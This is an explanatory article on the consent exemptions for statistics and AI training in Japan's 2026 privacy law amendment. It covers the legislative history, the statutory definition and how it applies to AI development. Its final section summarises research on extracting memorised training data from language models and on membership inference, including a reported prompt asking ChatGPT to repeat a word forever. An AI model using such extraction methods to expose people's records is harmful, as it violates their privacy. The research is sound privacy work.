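# Consent exemptions for statistics and AI training in Japan's 2026 privacy law amendment

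## Japanese privacy law before the exemptions, and how the amendment passed

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general privacy law for businesses and public bodies. In July 2026 the Diet, the national parliament, amended it so that organisations may, without the consent of the people concerned, give personal data to another organisation and collect sensitive information that is already public. Both are allowed only when the sole purpose is "statistics creation", a new legal term for analysing a large body of information to learn its trends or properties rather than anything about an individual. The term covers some AI development. Neither permission has taken effect, and the Personal Information Protection Commission ("the Commission"), the independent regulator that enforces the APPI, is still writing the rules that will determine their scope.

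### What the APPI protects

The Diet passed the APPI in 2003, and it took full effect in April 2005. Large amendments followed in 2015, 2020 and 2021, according to the Commission's *Points for Considering Personal Information Protection Policy* (2025). The 2021 amendment merged the separate laws for businesses and for public bodies into one. The APPI is a general law, and special statutes take precedence over it in some fields. The Commission's *Approach to Planning and Implementing Policies on Personal Information* (2025) gives national identity numbers and medicine as examples and adds that finance, health care and telecommunications also have their own guidelines.

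The duties differ by category of information, and six categories matter here.

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Personal information | Information about a living person that identifies them, alone or in easy combination with other information |
| Personal data | Personal information in a searchable database |
| Sensitive personal information | Creed, medical history, criminal record and other facts that can lead to discrimination; the statutory name is "special care-required personal information" |
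| Person-related information | Information about a person that does not by itself identify them, such as a browsing history tied to a cookie |
| Anonymised information | Individual-level records after processing, which no longer identify anyone and which nobody can restore |
| Pseudonymised information | Individual-level records after lighter processing, which identify no one unless someone combines them with other information |

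Three consent rules restrict pooling personal information or training an AI model on it. A business must specify what it will use personal information for, and Article 18 requires the person's consent for use beyond that purpose. Article 20(2) requires consent before a business acquires sensitive personal information, and Article 27(1) requires consent before it gives personal data to a third party. Each rule has exceptions, for instance where another law requires the disclosure, or where someone's life is at risk and consent is hard to get.

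A software company might want to study the purchase and prescription records that a pharmacy chain keeps to serve its customers, looking for patterns in how people take their medicines. The chain cannot share the records without the customers' consent (Article 27(1)). Unless it told customers about such a use, it also needs their consent to go beyond the purpose it gave them (Article 18). The software company needs consent too, because it would be acquiring medical histories (Article 20(2)). Asking a million customers is slow and expensive, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

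Article 20(2) poses a different problem for AI developers who gather text from the web, because a program that copies pages in bulk will also collect details of people's illnesses and convictions. In June 2023 the Commission warned OpenAI about this and asked it to delete sensitive information, or make it unidentifiable, before turning the collected data into a training dataset, as the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) recounts in *Report on the Promulgation of the 2026 Amended APPI*.

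Enforcement was weak, though. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, said in Business Lawyers' *Asking Professor Katsuya Uga about the 2026 APPI Amendment* (2026) that the Commission hardly ever ordered a business to stop. It could normally do so only after the business had ignored a recommendation and serious harm to someone's rights was imminent. Emergency orders didn't require a recommendation first, but Uga counted only one in twenty years.

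### The older ways to use data without consent

The APPI already allowed personal data to be used or shared without consent in several ways, but none suited a company that wanted to combine its records with another company's for commercial analysis.

The 2015 amendment introduced the category of anonymised information. A business that processes its records to the Commission's standard may share them without consent, but the recipient may not try to identify the people they describe. The business has to go through every record before sharing it, which is manageable for a table of purchases but laborious for doctors' notes or chat logs. The government made a similar argument in the Diet in 2026 to explain why it would not require every organisation to strip fields from records or pseudonymise them before sharing them under the new exemption. It told members that deleting fields from structured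 data is easy, but that much data is unstructured and a uniform duty would heavily burden hospitals and others that hold it (Watanabe summarises the exchange).

Pseudonymised information, introduced by the 2020 amendment, takes less work to produce. A company replaces names and other identifying details, keeps the rest, and may then use the records internally for new purposes, such as training a model on old customer files. But it generally may not give them to a third party, so this category does little for companies that need to combine their data.

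A business also needs no consent to entrust personal data to a contractor that processes it only on the business's behalf, because the law does not treat this as sharing data with a third party. The business must instead supervise the contractor, which includes choosing a suitable one, signing a contract and keeping track of what happens to the data. This works well for outsourced analysis, but not when the contractor wants to keep something for itself or serve several clients from a common pool. According to Watanabe, a contractor may not train a general-purpose model on a client's data or analyse several clients' data mixed together. The Commission acknowledged that some contractors had gone beyond their instructions when it set out its plans for the amendment in January 2026.

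Universities have had more freedom under the APPI, which once exempted academic research entirely. Osaka Prefecture's *On the Amendment of the APPI* (2021) explains that the 2021 amendment replaced this exemption with exceptions to specific duties, partly in view of the European Union's assessment of whether Japan protects data adequately. A company can benefit through joint research with a university, but it cannot relabel product development as research because, in Watanabe's reading, the real aim of the work is what counts. It was unclear whether a hospital qualified as an academic research institution, so the 2026 amendment settles the question in the hospital's favour.

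Part of the amendment tightens another route, "opt-out" sharing, in which a business files a notice with the Commission and may then give personal data to others unless the person objects. Sellers of name lists use this route. It has never been available for sensitive personal information.

### From a periodic review to a bill

The amendment came out of a routine review. When the Diet amended the APPI in 2020, it told the government to re-examine the law every three years, taking into account international trends, new technology and the industries that rely on personal information. The Commission began the current review in November 2023. It published an interim report on 27 June 2024 and received 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals, according to its *How to Proceed with the Three-Year Review* (2025). It then held hearings with experts, business associations and consumer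 groups, and regrouped the open questions in January 2025.

Two weeks later, on 5 February, the Commission's *Approach to the Institutional Issues of the APPI* (2025) proposed what became the exemptions. The Commission suggested allowing businesses to share personal data, and to collect sensitive information that is already public, without consent, provided that the data was guaranteed to be used only for statistics. It reasoned that demand was growing for analysis across data held by several businesses, and that making and using statistics that no longer correspond to particular individuals is unlikely to harm those individuals' rights.

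The justification depends mostly on the second ground, which is a claim about the finished statistic or model. Before either exists, one organisation must pass identifiable records to another, and a good deal can go wrong during the transfer. Much of the later argument in the Diet was about that step.

The Commission introduced AI into the proposal in a footnote, which noted that statistics creation would include AI development that can be classified as such. The footnote reappeared almost word for word in the papers of January and October 2026. Elsewhere in government, the emphasis shifted toward AI. By December 2025, the cabinet's Basic Plan on AI listed the consent change among its measures to speed up the use of AI, with the aim of making this kind of development easier.

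By 16 April 2025, eight experts and 22 organisations had submitted views on the direction of the review. The organisations listed in the Commission's *Summary of Opinions on How to Proceed with the Review* (2025) include the business federation Keidanren, the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Japan Medical Association, the national bar federation and several consumer groups.

On 13 June 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic policy on the use of data, along with several related plans, and called for an early APPI bill. In its regulatory reform plan of the same day, it asked the Commission to reconsider the consent requirement where the only aim is general analysis with no link to individuals. It also asked for stronger enforcement after the fact, to keep the law balanced. The final act kept this pairing of looser consent rules and stronger enforcement. The data policy also led to a separate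 law on how private firms may use government-held data, described in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Outline of the Bill to Amend the Digital Administration and Information Processing Acts*. The lawyer Yoichiro Itakura (2026), in *The Second Three-Year Review of the APPI and the State of Data-Use Legislation*, told a seminar that the government regarded the APPI amendment as the premise for this wider programme.

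The Commission settled its plan on 9 January 2026, in *Reform Policy for the Three-Year Review of the APPI* (2026). The consent exemptions came first in the first of four groups of changes. The Commission had suggested them only briefly a year earlier, and it now said it expected to limit them, through its own rules, to activities with little risk of harming people's rights. For the most serious violations, the plan also included a surcharge, an administrative fine based on the money gained from the violation. The Commission dropped its earlier idea of letting consumer organisations go to court to stop unlawful processing and recover losses. It cited unresolved questions about how this would fit with existing consumer law, and about relations among the groups it would affect.

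The amendment also includes protections for children under 16, notice requirements for facial-recognition data and a right to demand that its use stop, direct duties for contractors, and looser rules on telling people about low-risk data breaches.

### The votes in the Diet

The cabinet approved and submitted the bill on 7 April 2026. A special committee of the House of Representatives, the lower chamber, questioned the government on 12 May, heard outside experts on 14 May and passed the bill on 21 May. The exemptions dominated the debate from the first day, when the government confirmed that they could cover unpublished medical histories with names attached.

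The full lower house passed the bill on 26 May. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party voted for it with the opposition Democratic Party for the People, while the Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito voted against, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*.

On 8 July, a committee of the House of Councillors, the upper chamber, rejected an opposition amendment that would have excluded sensitive personal information from the exemptions. It then approved the bill with the votes of the same three parties and Team Mirai. The Communist Party, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the small group Okinawa no Kaze opposed it, as Shimbun Akahata reported in *Bill to Revise the APPI Passes Committee* (2026). Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the bill a marked step back for the protection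 of personal information. The full chamber enacted the bill on 10 July with the votes of the coalition, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). The government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026.

The Diet enacted the amendment on 10 July 2026, the date also given by the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert in *House of Councillors adopted Bill amending Act on Protection of Personal Information* (2026). Some web pages wrongly give 14 April, when the bill was a week old and neither chamber had voted on it.

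Opponents thought the amendment changed the purpose of the APPI. In a briefing of 13 June, the office of the opposition politician Ryo Koriyama (2026) described two decades in which the Diet had kept adding protection, and warned that the law's emphasis could now shift towards data flows in which the person concerned plays no part. Watanabe rejects the label of deregulation, arguing that the Diet added a new route for using data but attached heavy duties of publicity and restraint. Uga also saw an attempt at balance, and valued the stronger enforcement most. The two sides are partly addressing different concerns. Koriyama's office was concerned about people losing a say over their data, and the duties Watanabe lists fall on organisations and do not restore that say.

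Each committee attached a supplementary resolution of 14 points, a non-binding statement of how the government should carry out the law. Seven parliamentary groups sponsored the upper house resolution. Only four parties had voted for the bill there, so some of its opponents must also have sponsored the resolution.

The two texts follow the same outline, but their differences reflect a change in attitude between May and July. On statistics creation, the lower house committee asked for reliable safeguards against identifying people, and asked the government not to interpret the concept so narrowly that its practical scope shrinks. The upper house committee instead asked the government to interpret the concept "properly", and added that the safeguards must take account of the risk that an AI model identifies a particular person or infers sensitive facts about them. It also asked the Commission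 to make the handling of sensitive information under the exemptions a priority for supervision. Both committees wanted the Commission to have more staff and money, and to consult the public before making the rules.

### What applies when

According to Watanabe, the amendment takes effect in stages. A few preparatory provisions, such as those on drafting orders, applied from promulgation on 17 July 2026. Some of the penalty provisions follow on 17 January 2027, including a fine of up to 100,000 yen for lying to a business that asks, before an opt-out transfer, who the recipient is and what it wants the data for. The main body, including the exemptions and the surcharge, takes effect on a date the cabinet will choose, no later than 16 July 2028.

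The old consent rules apply in full until the exemptions take effect. A company that relied on the exemptions to share customer records for AI training now would be breaking Article 27(1) unless an existing exception covered it.

The cabinet may well use most of the time it has. The 2015 and 2020 amendments each took full effect close to two years after enactment, in May 2017 and April 2022. In February 2026, before the bill reached the Diet, Itakura guessed that it would take effect in April 2027 or April 2028, since the start of a financial year is convenient. The rules were still in outline in October 2026, so April 2028 looks more likely.

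### The rules still to come

The act leaves much of the exemptions' scope to cabinet orders and rules. The Commission drew up a plan for its work after enactment (2026) at the end of July, and a draft *Overall Picture of the Matters for Cabinet Orders and Rules* (2026) in August. On 1 October its secretariat presented a draft on the exemptions, *Basic Approach to Preparing the Cabinet Orders and Rules, Part 2* (2026), which also covers contractors and breach reports. The secretariat left the remaining subjects and the guidelines for later meetings.

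The October draft leaves the details of the exemptions to the Commission and none to cabinet orders. The Commission's binding rules will determine which kinds of statistics and AI development carry little enough risk to qualify, what an organisation must publish and how, and what a recipient abroad must have in place. Guidelines and published answers to questions will use worked examples to address the harder question of when a developer really "needs" a given piece of data. The secretariat also outlined the internal arrangements it would expect of anyone who relies on the exemptions, such as measures against restoring the original data and the deletion of data no longer needed.

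These statements set a direction but do not give the wording of a rule. The government told the Diet that it would listen to a wide range of interests, including start-ups, and would write guidelines built around familiar examples, with checklists. The Commission held a public consultation from 29 October to 27 November 2026 on a different subject, additions to the security guidance for businesses, such as multi-factor authentication, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Commission to Add Multi-Factor Authentication to Its Examples of Security Measures* (2026).

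## What counts as statistics creation, and which AI development qualifies

Both exemptions depend on the definition of statistics creation in Article 2(13) of the amended act. If an organisation's work falls outside that definition, the old consent rules apply even if it meets the other conditions. The article does not mention AI, and only lawyers in private practice have tried to work out in detail which AI development qualifies.

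Finished statistics were outside the APPI long before the amendment, because an average or a total is not information about any individual. The steps that produce them were harder to classify. *The APPI Amendment Bill and Generative AI* (Watanabe, Koshida et al., 2026) notes that the old text did not settle how far an analysis could go before it became an analysis of individuals, whether training a language model on personal information was a "use" of that information, or whether a company that kept the trained model was holding personal data. Public bodies already had an exception for passing on data for "the making of statistics". The amendment widens that exception to cover the new term, as the Commission had proposed in February 2025, so they can also pass on data for AI development.

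### The elements of Article 2(13)

In paraphrase, statistics creation means making statistics, or otherwise extracting and analysing information about the elements of a large body of information, to produce information about the trends or properties of that body. The information produced must not be about an individual, and the Commission's rules must specify the activity as carrying little risk to people's rights and interests.

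The source material must be a large body of information. Watanabe contrasts an analysis of what 100,000 people buy, which qualifies, with a judgement of one person's creditworthiness, which does not. The article sets no minimum, and it refers to the amount of information rather than the number of people. An analysis of a year of readings from one person's smartwatch would still not qualify, even if the readings are arguably a large body of information, because the result would be about the wearer.

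The organisation must then extract, classify, compare or otherwise analyse the data. This requirement is broad enough to cover almost any computation, including training a neural network. Its wording closely resembles the definition of "information analysis" in Japan's Copyright Act, which already lets developers copy protected works to train models. The requirement excludes passing data along unchanged, so a company that just collects records and resells them has not created statistics.

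The analysis must produce information about the trends or properties of the whole group. Two more of Watanabe's examples are the prevalence of an illness in a population, which would count, and a guess at one person's medical history, which would not.

Most of the restriction comes from the next element, that the result must not be "information about an individual". This rules out more than personal information, although Legal 500's *Japan* (2026), an English-language guide to the bill, paraphrases it as a requirement that the result not be personal information. Personal information has to identify someone, and plenty of information about individuals doesn't. A line in a dataset that reads "woman, 84, takes a drug for Parkinson's disease" may identify nobody, but it is still about one woman. In their *Article-by-Article Commentary on the 2026 APPI Amendment Bill* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues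 explain that statistics fall outside even the category of person-related information, as long as nothing in them corresponds to a specific person.

The last element is low risk, which the statute leaves to the Commission to decide. An analysis that meets every other element qualifies only if the Commission's rule covers it. Takashi Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* (2026), therefore described the term as "not a free pass". Watanabe expects that an analysis will fail this element if it aims to discriminate between people, select them or solicit their custom. The Commission has not confirmed that, and its October 2026 draft takes a different approach to risk.

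### The condition falls on the result

Apart from the size of the source material, these elements concern what the organisation does and what it produces. None requires the source data to be anonymous. According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that it would set no advance limit on the kinds of personal information a recipient could receive. A recipient can therefore start from fully identified records, though a separate rule requires it to need the data it receives.

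Anonymised information keeps a separate record for each person, while statistics do not. Suppose a pharmacy chain holds the record "Hanako Sato, 84, Matsumoto City, drug X since March 2024". To pseudonymise it, the chain replaces the name with a code. To anonymise it, the chain might reduce it to "woman, 80s, Nagano Prefecture, drug X since 2024", after checking that nobody can trace or restore the original. Sato still has her own row, though it is less specific. A statistic combines many customers into one figure, such as "12% of the chain's customers over 80 in Nagano take drug X".

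The government relied on this difference when members of the Diet asked about the danger of re-identification. It replied that the risk was extremely low because statistics creation requires an organisation to process personal information until it is no longer about an individual, which generalises it further than pseudonymised or anonymised information (Watanabe reports the exchange). The reply is convincing for a table of percentages, but an expert witness asked the committee whether it is also true of an AI model.

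The comparison also covers only the end product. Data is anonymised before it is shared, but under the new exemption the recipient may see Sato's name, age and medicine, and generalises the data afterwards on its computers. Readers of the published table learn less about Sato than they would from an anonymised record, but the recipient's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could learn much more.

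### Three results from the same records

Suppose the chain gives a software company the prescription records of 100,000 customers, with names, addresses, dates of birth, drugs and pickup dates. The company wants to know why people stop taking their medicine.

It first divides Japan into eight regions, with an average of 12,500 customers in each. The table might show that in one region 1,500 of 12,500 customers, or 12%, collected a repeat prescription late. This is a trend in a large body of information and doesn't describe any particular customer. The work counts as statistics creation if the Commission's rule covers it.

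Next, the company divides the same table more finely, with a row for each of about 1,700 municipalities and a column for each of ten age bands. That makes about 17,000 cells, averaging about six customers each. For a drug that only 1,000 of the customers take, there are 17 cells per patient, and nearly every occupied cell would hold one person if the patients were spread evenly. One cell might show a single patient in her eighties, in a mountain village, who takes a drug for Parkinson's disease. The table contains no names, but a neighbour could easily work out who she is, so that cell is information about an individual. Watanabe lists output this detailed, from which a reader could infer a person, a shop or a company, among the kinds of processing that will remain hard to justify.

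The usual remedy is to merge municipalities or blank out small cells. Article 2(13) sets no minimum cell size, and Watanabe expects the Commission's rules and guidelines to set criteria for when a result no longer corresponds to anyone. Even with a fixed minimum, comparing tables could reveal information about a person when each table looks safe on its own. If a monthly table shows 40 patients in a district in March and 39 in April, and only one customer moved away in between, a reader who knows who moved can work out what that person takes. Both Diet committees asked for measures to stop anyone from identifying people by matching results with other information, as in this example.

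Finally, the company scores each of the 100,000 customers from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to stop taking their medicine, and sends the list back so that pharmacists can call those with the highest scores. This is not statistics creation, even if the calls help those customers, because each line of the list is about one person. Replacing the names with customer numbers would not change that. The government told the Diet that scoring individuals falls outside the definition, and so does using the data for personal advertising or sales.

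The company could have stopped one step earlier, with a finding such as "customers who collect late twice in a year are three times as likely to stop within six months". That finding describes the records as a whole. By then the company has learned nearly everything it needs to produce the scores, but it has not yet produced information about any particular person.

There is some doubt about whether the company may match individuals' records on the way to a general result. If it also had purchase records from a supermarket, it would have to match each customer across both databases to find out whether people who buy certain foods stop their medicine sooner. The final table could be as general as the regional one. Watanabe nevertheless lists matching one person across several services, and matching shared data person by person with a company's own database, as processing that remains hard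 to justify, without tying the point to a particular article. Keeping linked profiles as a product would certainly not qualify. But if temporary matching were also ruled out, the exemption would be much less useful, since the Commission proposed it to meet demand for analysis across the data of several businesses. The text of Article 2(13), which concerns the information produced, favours allowing temporary matching.

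### Four conditions on the organisation

The Commission's secretariat gave the first indication of how it will treat the low-risk element in its draft of 1 October 2026. It describes statistics creation as the making of AI models or statistics from which any correspondence with specific individuals has gone, by an organisation with suitable arrangements in place. There are four of these:

- preventing use of the data for other purposes;
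- preventing unlawful sharing with third parties;
- keeping the data secure, which includes measures against restoring the source data;
- deleting data that the organisation no longer needs.

The secretariat presents the arrangements as part of the definition, rather than as duties that begin once an organisation is using the exemption. If the final rule keeps that structure, a company could train a general model and still not have engaged in statistics creation, because it had no system for deleting old data. It would therefore have had no legal basis for acquiring or receiving the data from the start.

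The first two arrangements depend mostly on internal discipline. At an AI company, research, product, sales and marketing teams may all want the same dataset. Watanabe and colleagues say discipline there would involve labeling the data as exempt, restricting access, recording each purpose, requiring approval before any new use, and keeping audit logs. They see the main danger as reuse inside the company that staff may not think of as a new use.

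The measures against restoration apply to the finished product as well as the stored data. For a table, they would include checks for small cells and for differences between successive editions. For a model, they would have to address the risk that someone extracts training records.

Deletion may be the most awkward requirement for AI developers, who like to keep a training dataset for the next model. Watanabe and colleagues doubt that a second-generation model always counts as the same project as the first. If its purpose, functions, market or kind of output differ greatly, they think the developer probably needs a new public notice or another legal basis. If so, a developer could not keep exempt data indefinitely on the ground that some future model might need it. The government has also said that the rules will require recipients to remove unnecessary data items throughout a project.

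These conditions govern an organisation's conduct but do not limit the subject or purpose of its analysis. A lender that studies which neighbourhoods repay their loans can satisfy all four. The draft therefore does not yet exclude analysis for selection or solicitation, which Watanabe expects to be ruled out as too risky. The Commission could still add such limits in its final rule. The government told the Diet that it would not set up prior review or third-party audits, so each organisation will first decide for itself whether its work qualifies.

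### AI development, stage by stage

"AI development" covers several different activities, and the answer changes from one to the next. The table shows the positions taken so far.

| Activity | Does it qualify? | Who has taken this position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on bulk data | Probably | Watanabe and colleagues; Legal 500 expects typical training to qualify |
| Fine-tuning on the general knowledge of a field | It can | Watanabe and colleagues |
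| Fine-tuning on a person's history or preferences | Probably not | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Training on human feedback | Only if the feedback is about general quality | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Prompts and retrieval that contain personal data | Needs another legal basis | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Scoring individuals | No | The government |
| Estimating a person's health risk and showing it to them | Needs careful examination | Watanabe |

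The statute does not explicitly settle any of these cases. The Commission's footnote on AI development "that can be classified as" statistics creation is circular, though the October draft at least puts AI models on the same footing as statistics. Most of the finer distinctions come from a single law firm, Miyake, where Watanabe and the co-authors practise. Its readings are careful, but the Commission could disagree with them.

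In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) to predict what comes next. Watanabe and colleagues think pretraining probably qualifies as statistics creation, because the model acquires grammar, patterns of language and general knowledge of the world rather than information about particular people. Legal 500 goes a little further. It says typical training should fall within the definition, and expects the practical difficulty to be meeting the attached conditions. Both views assume that the trained model is not information about an individual. Evidence that models can retain parts of their training data casts doubt on that assumption.

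Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data, and whether it qualifies depends on the content of that data. A developer might train a model on 50,000 anonymous insurance disputes to give it general knowledge of how such disputes usually go. The same developer might train a copy on one customer's emails and purchases so that it writes and recommends as that customer would like. Watanabe and colleagues place the second model outside the definition, or close to the edge, because it has learned one person's habits. They treat human feedback in the same way. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it towards the ones they prefer. Training on anonymous ratings of accuracy or politeness can qualify, but training a model to learn one user's tastes probably can't.

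Retrieval is different because it involves no training. When a clinic's assistant program looks up a patient's chart, places it in the prompt and asks the model for a summary, the model doesn't change, and the output describes one patient rather than a trend. Watanabe and colleagues therefore treat personal data in prompts and retrieval as needing its own legal basis. A company can't justify its everyday use of an AI system on the grounds that the system was trained under the exemption.

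Models that score applicants, borrowers or patients are the hardest to classify. Watanabe places AI that scores job candidates outside the exemption in principle, and calls AI that infers someone's politics, medical history or creditworthiness either outside it or high-risk. Watanabe's test is whether the output "returns to" an individual. But a scoring system involves two acts. A developer first trains a model on the records of many borrowers to produce numerical weights that describe how income, debts and late payments relate to default. A lender then runs the model on one applicant and gets a score. The score is about an individual, so the second act is clearly outside the exemption. The weights produced by the first act, however, look very much like the trends of a large body of information.

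Watanabe and colleagues discuss building such models, and object mainly to diverting data collected for another purpose. If a developer announced that it was collecting data for general pretraining and then used the data to build a hiring or credit model, it would probably have exceeded its published purpose. They add that such use tends to stray from producing trends or properties. This leaves open the case of a developer that announces a credit model from the outset.

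The government's own examples suggest that training and use have to be treated separately. The minister in charge, explaining that names would often be unnecessary, gave the example of images used to follow the course of pancreatic cancer (Watanabe). A model trained on such images is useful only when a doctor runs it on a particular patient. If later use on individuals disqualified the training, most medical AI would fall outside the exemption, which the government can hardly have intended. If training a diagnostic model qualifies, it is difficult to see how the wording of Article 2(13) alone could exclude training a credit model. Any distinction between them would have to come from the low-risk element, and so from the Commission.

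The two Diet committees gave the Commission somewhat different guidance on cases like this. The lower house committee asked that the concept not be read narrowly, which favours letting the training of a credit or hiring model qualify. The upper house committee asked for a "proper" interpretation, which the official text ties to two aims: that AI research not be deterred too much and that people's rights be properly protected. "Properly" is vague enough that the Commission could comply with both resolutions whatever it decided. Still, the upper house text came later, after the argument about profiling, so it gives the Commission some justification if it chooses to exclude certain kinds of model by name.

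### When a finished model judges people

Suppose three lenders share the records of 100,000 borrowers with a developer, who lawfully produces a model from them. Among other patterns, the model has learned that 6% of people who paid a phone bill late default, compared with 2% of everyone else. One of the lenders then runs the model on a new applicant who once paid a phone bill late, and refuses the loan.

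The exemption's limits do little to protect this applicant. They forbid the developer to use the source data, including copies and processed versions, for anything beyond the published purpose, but only while the material remains information about a living individual, as Watanabe and colleagues explain in their notes on the definitions. A model that meets Article 2(13) is by definition no longer such information, so the restriction on purpose doesn't bind others who obtain it. The applicant's own records may never have been in the training data. Simple tables raise the same problem. An insurer could use a table of illness by district to raise its prices in the districts with the most illness. The output test doesn't prevent such uses of general results against individuals, because it only stops a result from revealing facts about a particular person.

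The remaining protection is the ordinary law on the applicant's own data. The lender must have told applicants what it would use their information for, and Article 19 prohibits it from using personal information in a way that could encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts. Article 19 applies to every business that handles personal information, and the October draft confirms that it also binds organisations using the exemptions.

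Diet members, including some from the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Democratic Party for the People, raised the possibility that companies would link parents' income to children's school results and use the profiles to discriminate. Questions in the upper house also covered hiring, credit, insurance, refusing to do business with people and charging them different prices, and whether Japan needed profiling rules like those in European law. On 17 June, the Communist member Mikishi Daimon argued that the government should legislate against rights violations by AI and not leave prevention to companies, Shimbun Akahata reported.

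The government replied that existing law was enough for now. It said Article 19 could apply to developing or using AI in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination, and that laws in each field already address discriminatory treatment. This answer holds in some cases. For example, an employer whose model rejects candidates on a ground that employment law forbids would face legal trouble under both Article 19 and employment law.

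Article 19 offers little protection to the refused borrower. Declining a loan because a model predicts default is not generally unlawful, even if the prediction was wrong about her. The word "unjust" in Article 19 might cover more than "unlawful", but the government's replies, as Watanabe reports them, referred only to unlawful discrimination. Article 19 also does not require the lender to tell applicants that a model scored them, or to explain the score. Those who wanted profiling rules sought controls on the decision itself, whatever the origin of the model, but the government offered a prohibition that applies only to the worst uses.

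A lender could already train a model on its own customers' records, so the exemptions are not the only reason for such rules. But the exemptions make it easier to build models from many companies' records, and these models are likely to be more accurate and to cover more of people's lives. In the fifth point of their resolutions, both committees noted reports that companies can infer a person's beliefs from the advertisements they view or the things they buy. They asked the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, with foreign laws as a guide. The amendment requires a review every three years after it takes effect. If the exemptions start in April 2028 and the government waits for that review, it would not have to return to the question until 2031.

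## Whether a trained AI model can be free of personal information

The exemptions are based on the assumption that training an AI model breaks the link between a person's record and the finished model. Expert witnesses who wanted stronger protection disputed this in both houses of the Diet. According to Watanabe, they testified that training a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) is not anonymisation. Personal information in the training data does not automatically stop being personal information after training. An attacker might still recover records from the model, or find out whose records were used to train it.

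The government repeated its earlier answer that the law requires developers to achieve enough generalisation to make the risk extremely low. The witnesses doubted that training achieves this, and researchers have been testing for years whether it does.

### How a model can retain a record

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and contains no table of customers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token.

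A pharmacist's note about Hanako Sato, the pharmacy chain's customer, might read "Hanako Sato, 84, Matsumoto City, started drug X in March 2024". Training on this note makes the model a little more likely to produce "drug X" after the words that precede it. If thousands of similar notes have the same effect, the model learns a general pattern about older patients. But if Sato's note appears many times, or is too unusual for any general pattern to predict, the weights can come to encode the note itself, which researchers call memorisation. The same training process produces both results, and a developer can't tell which has occurred by looking at the weights.

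Extraction means getting memorised text out of a model. An attacker types the start of Sato's note and collects the model's continuations. If the model completes the note correctly 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the correct text at least once. The attacker still has to recognise it, which is easier for a long, distinctive passage than for the name of a common drug. A correct drug name might also be a good guess for a woman of 84. To find out whether the model had memorised it, a researcher would have to compare the model with one trained without Sato's note.

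Membership inference aims more narrowly to discover whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or most of it, and measures how well the model predicts it. An unusually good prediction suggests that it was in the training data. If the developer trained only on the records of people with Parkinson's disease, anyone who confirms that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

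### What researchers have recovered

Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that training data can be extracted from a real model. They generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, including details that appeared in only one training document. Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200, using methods that included asking it to repeat a single word forever.

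Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more exact test because a researcher can directly calculate how likely a model is to produce a given text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this test to Books3, a large collection of books that some developers had used for training. It gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 exactly. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorised a few almost entirely. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, it was more likely than not to produce the next 50 tokens word for word.

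The 42% figure can't be used to estimate how many patients a medical model would expose, because thousands of web pages quote Harry Potter, while Sato's note may exist in a single database.

In the same experiments, the researchers extracted passages found in Books3 even from a model whose developers had almost certainly not trained on that collection. The passages probably came from other websites that had quoted the books. Removing one source from the training data doesn't remove copies of its text from the other sources. Reports of a person's arrest can also be copied across news sites, forums and archives. The collection exemption covers sensitive information that is already public, so it will let developers gather some of the repeated text that models memorise most easily.

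In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data was random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If that figure also applies to larger models, one with 70 billion parameters can store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a fiftieth of a bit for each, so the model can't have stored most of its training data. It could still have stored information about a particular person, since it can reproduce much of Harry Potter.

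A model can hold a larger share of a small, specialised dataset. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 450 megabytes. If the pharmacy chain has a kilobyte of text on each of its 100,000 customers, their records come to 100 megabytes. The model would have room for all of them, though that doesn't prove that fine-tuning would make it memorise them. The number of passes also matters, because training on the same small dataset ten times in effect shows the model ten copies of Sato's note.

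### Why membership inference often fails

Results on membership inference are more favourable to the government. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the attacks did barely better than guessing. The models had seen an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so no single document had much influence.

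The weak results could have been due to poor attacks, so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method that needed far more computation. They trained many reference models, some with a given document and some without it, and used the differences to judge whether a target model had been trained on the document. Their models had between 10 million and one billion parameters. The attack did better than guessing, but under realistic training conditions it scored below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of training documents from the rest.

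An attacker with that score would be wrong about many people. The method also needs far more computing power than most attackers have, and data much like the original training set. But the results are averages over ordinary web documents, and an attack that does badly on average can still be right about a few unusual records. The record of a patient with a rare disease is more exposed than the typical web page in these experiments.

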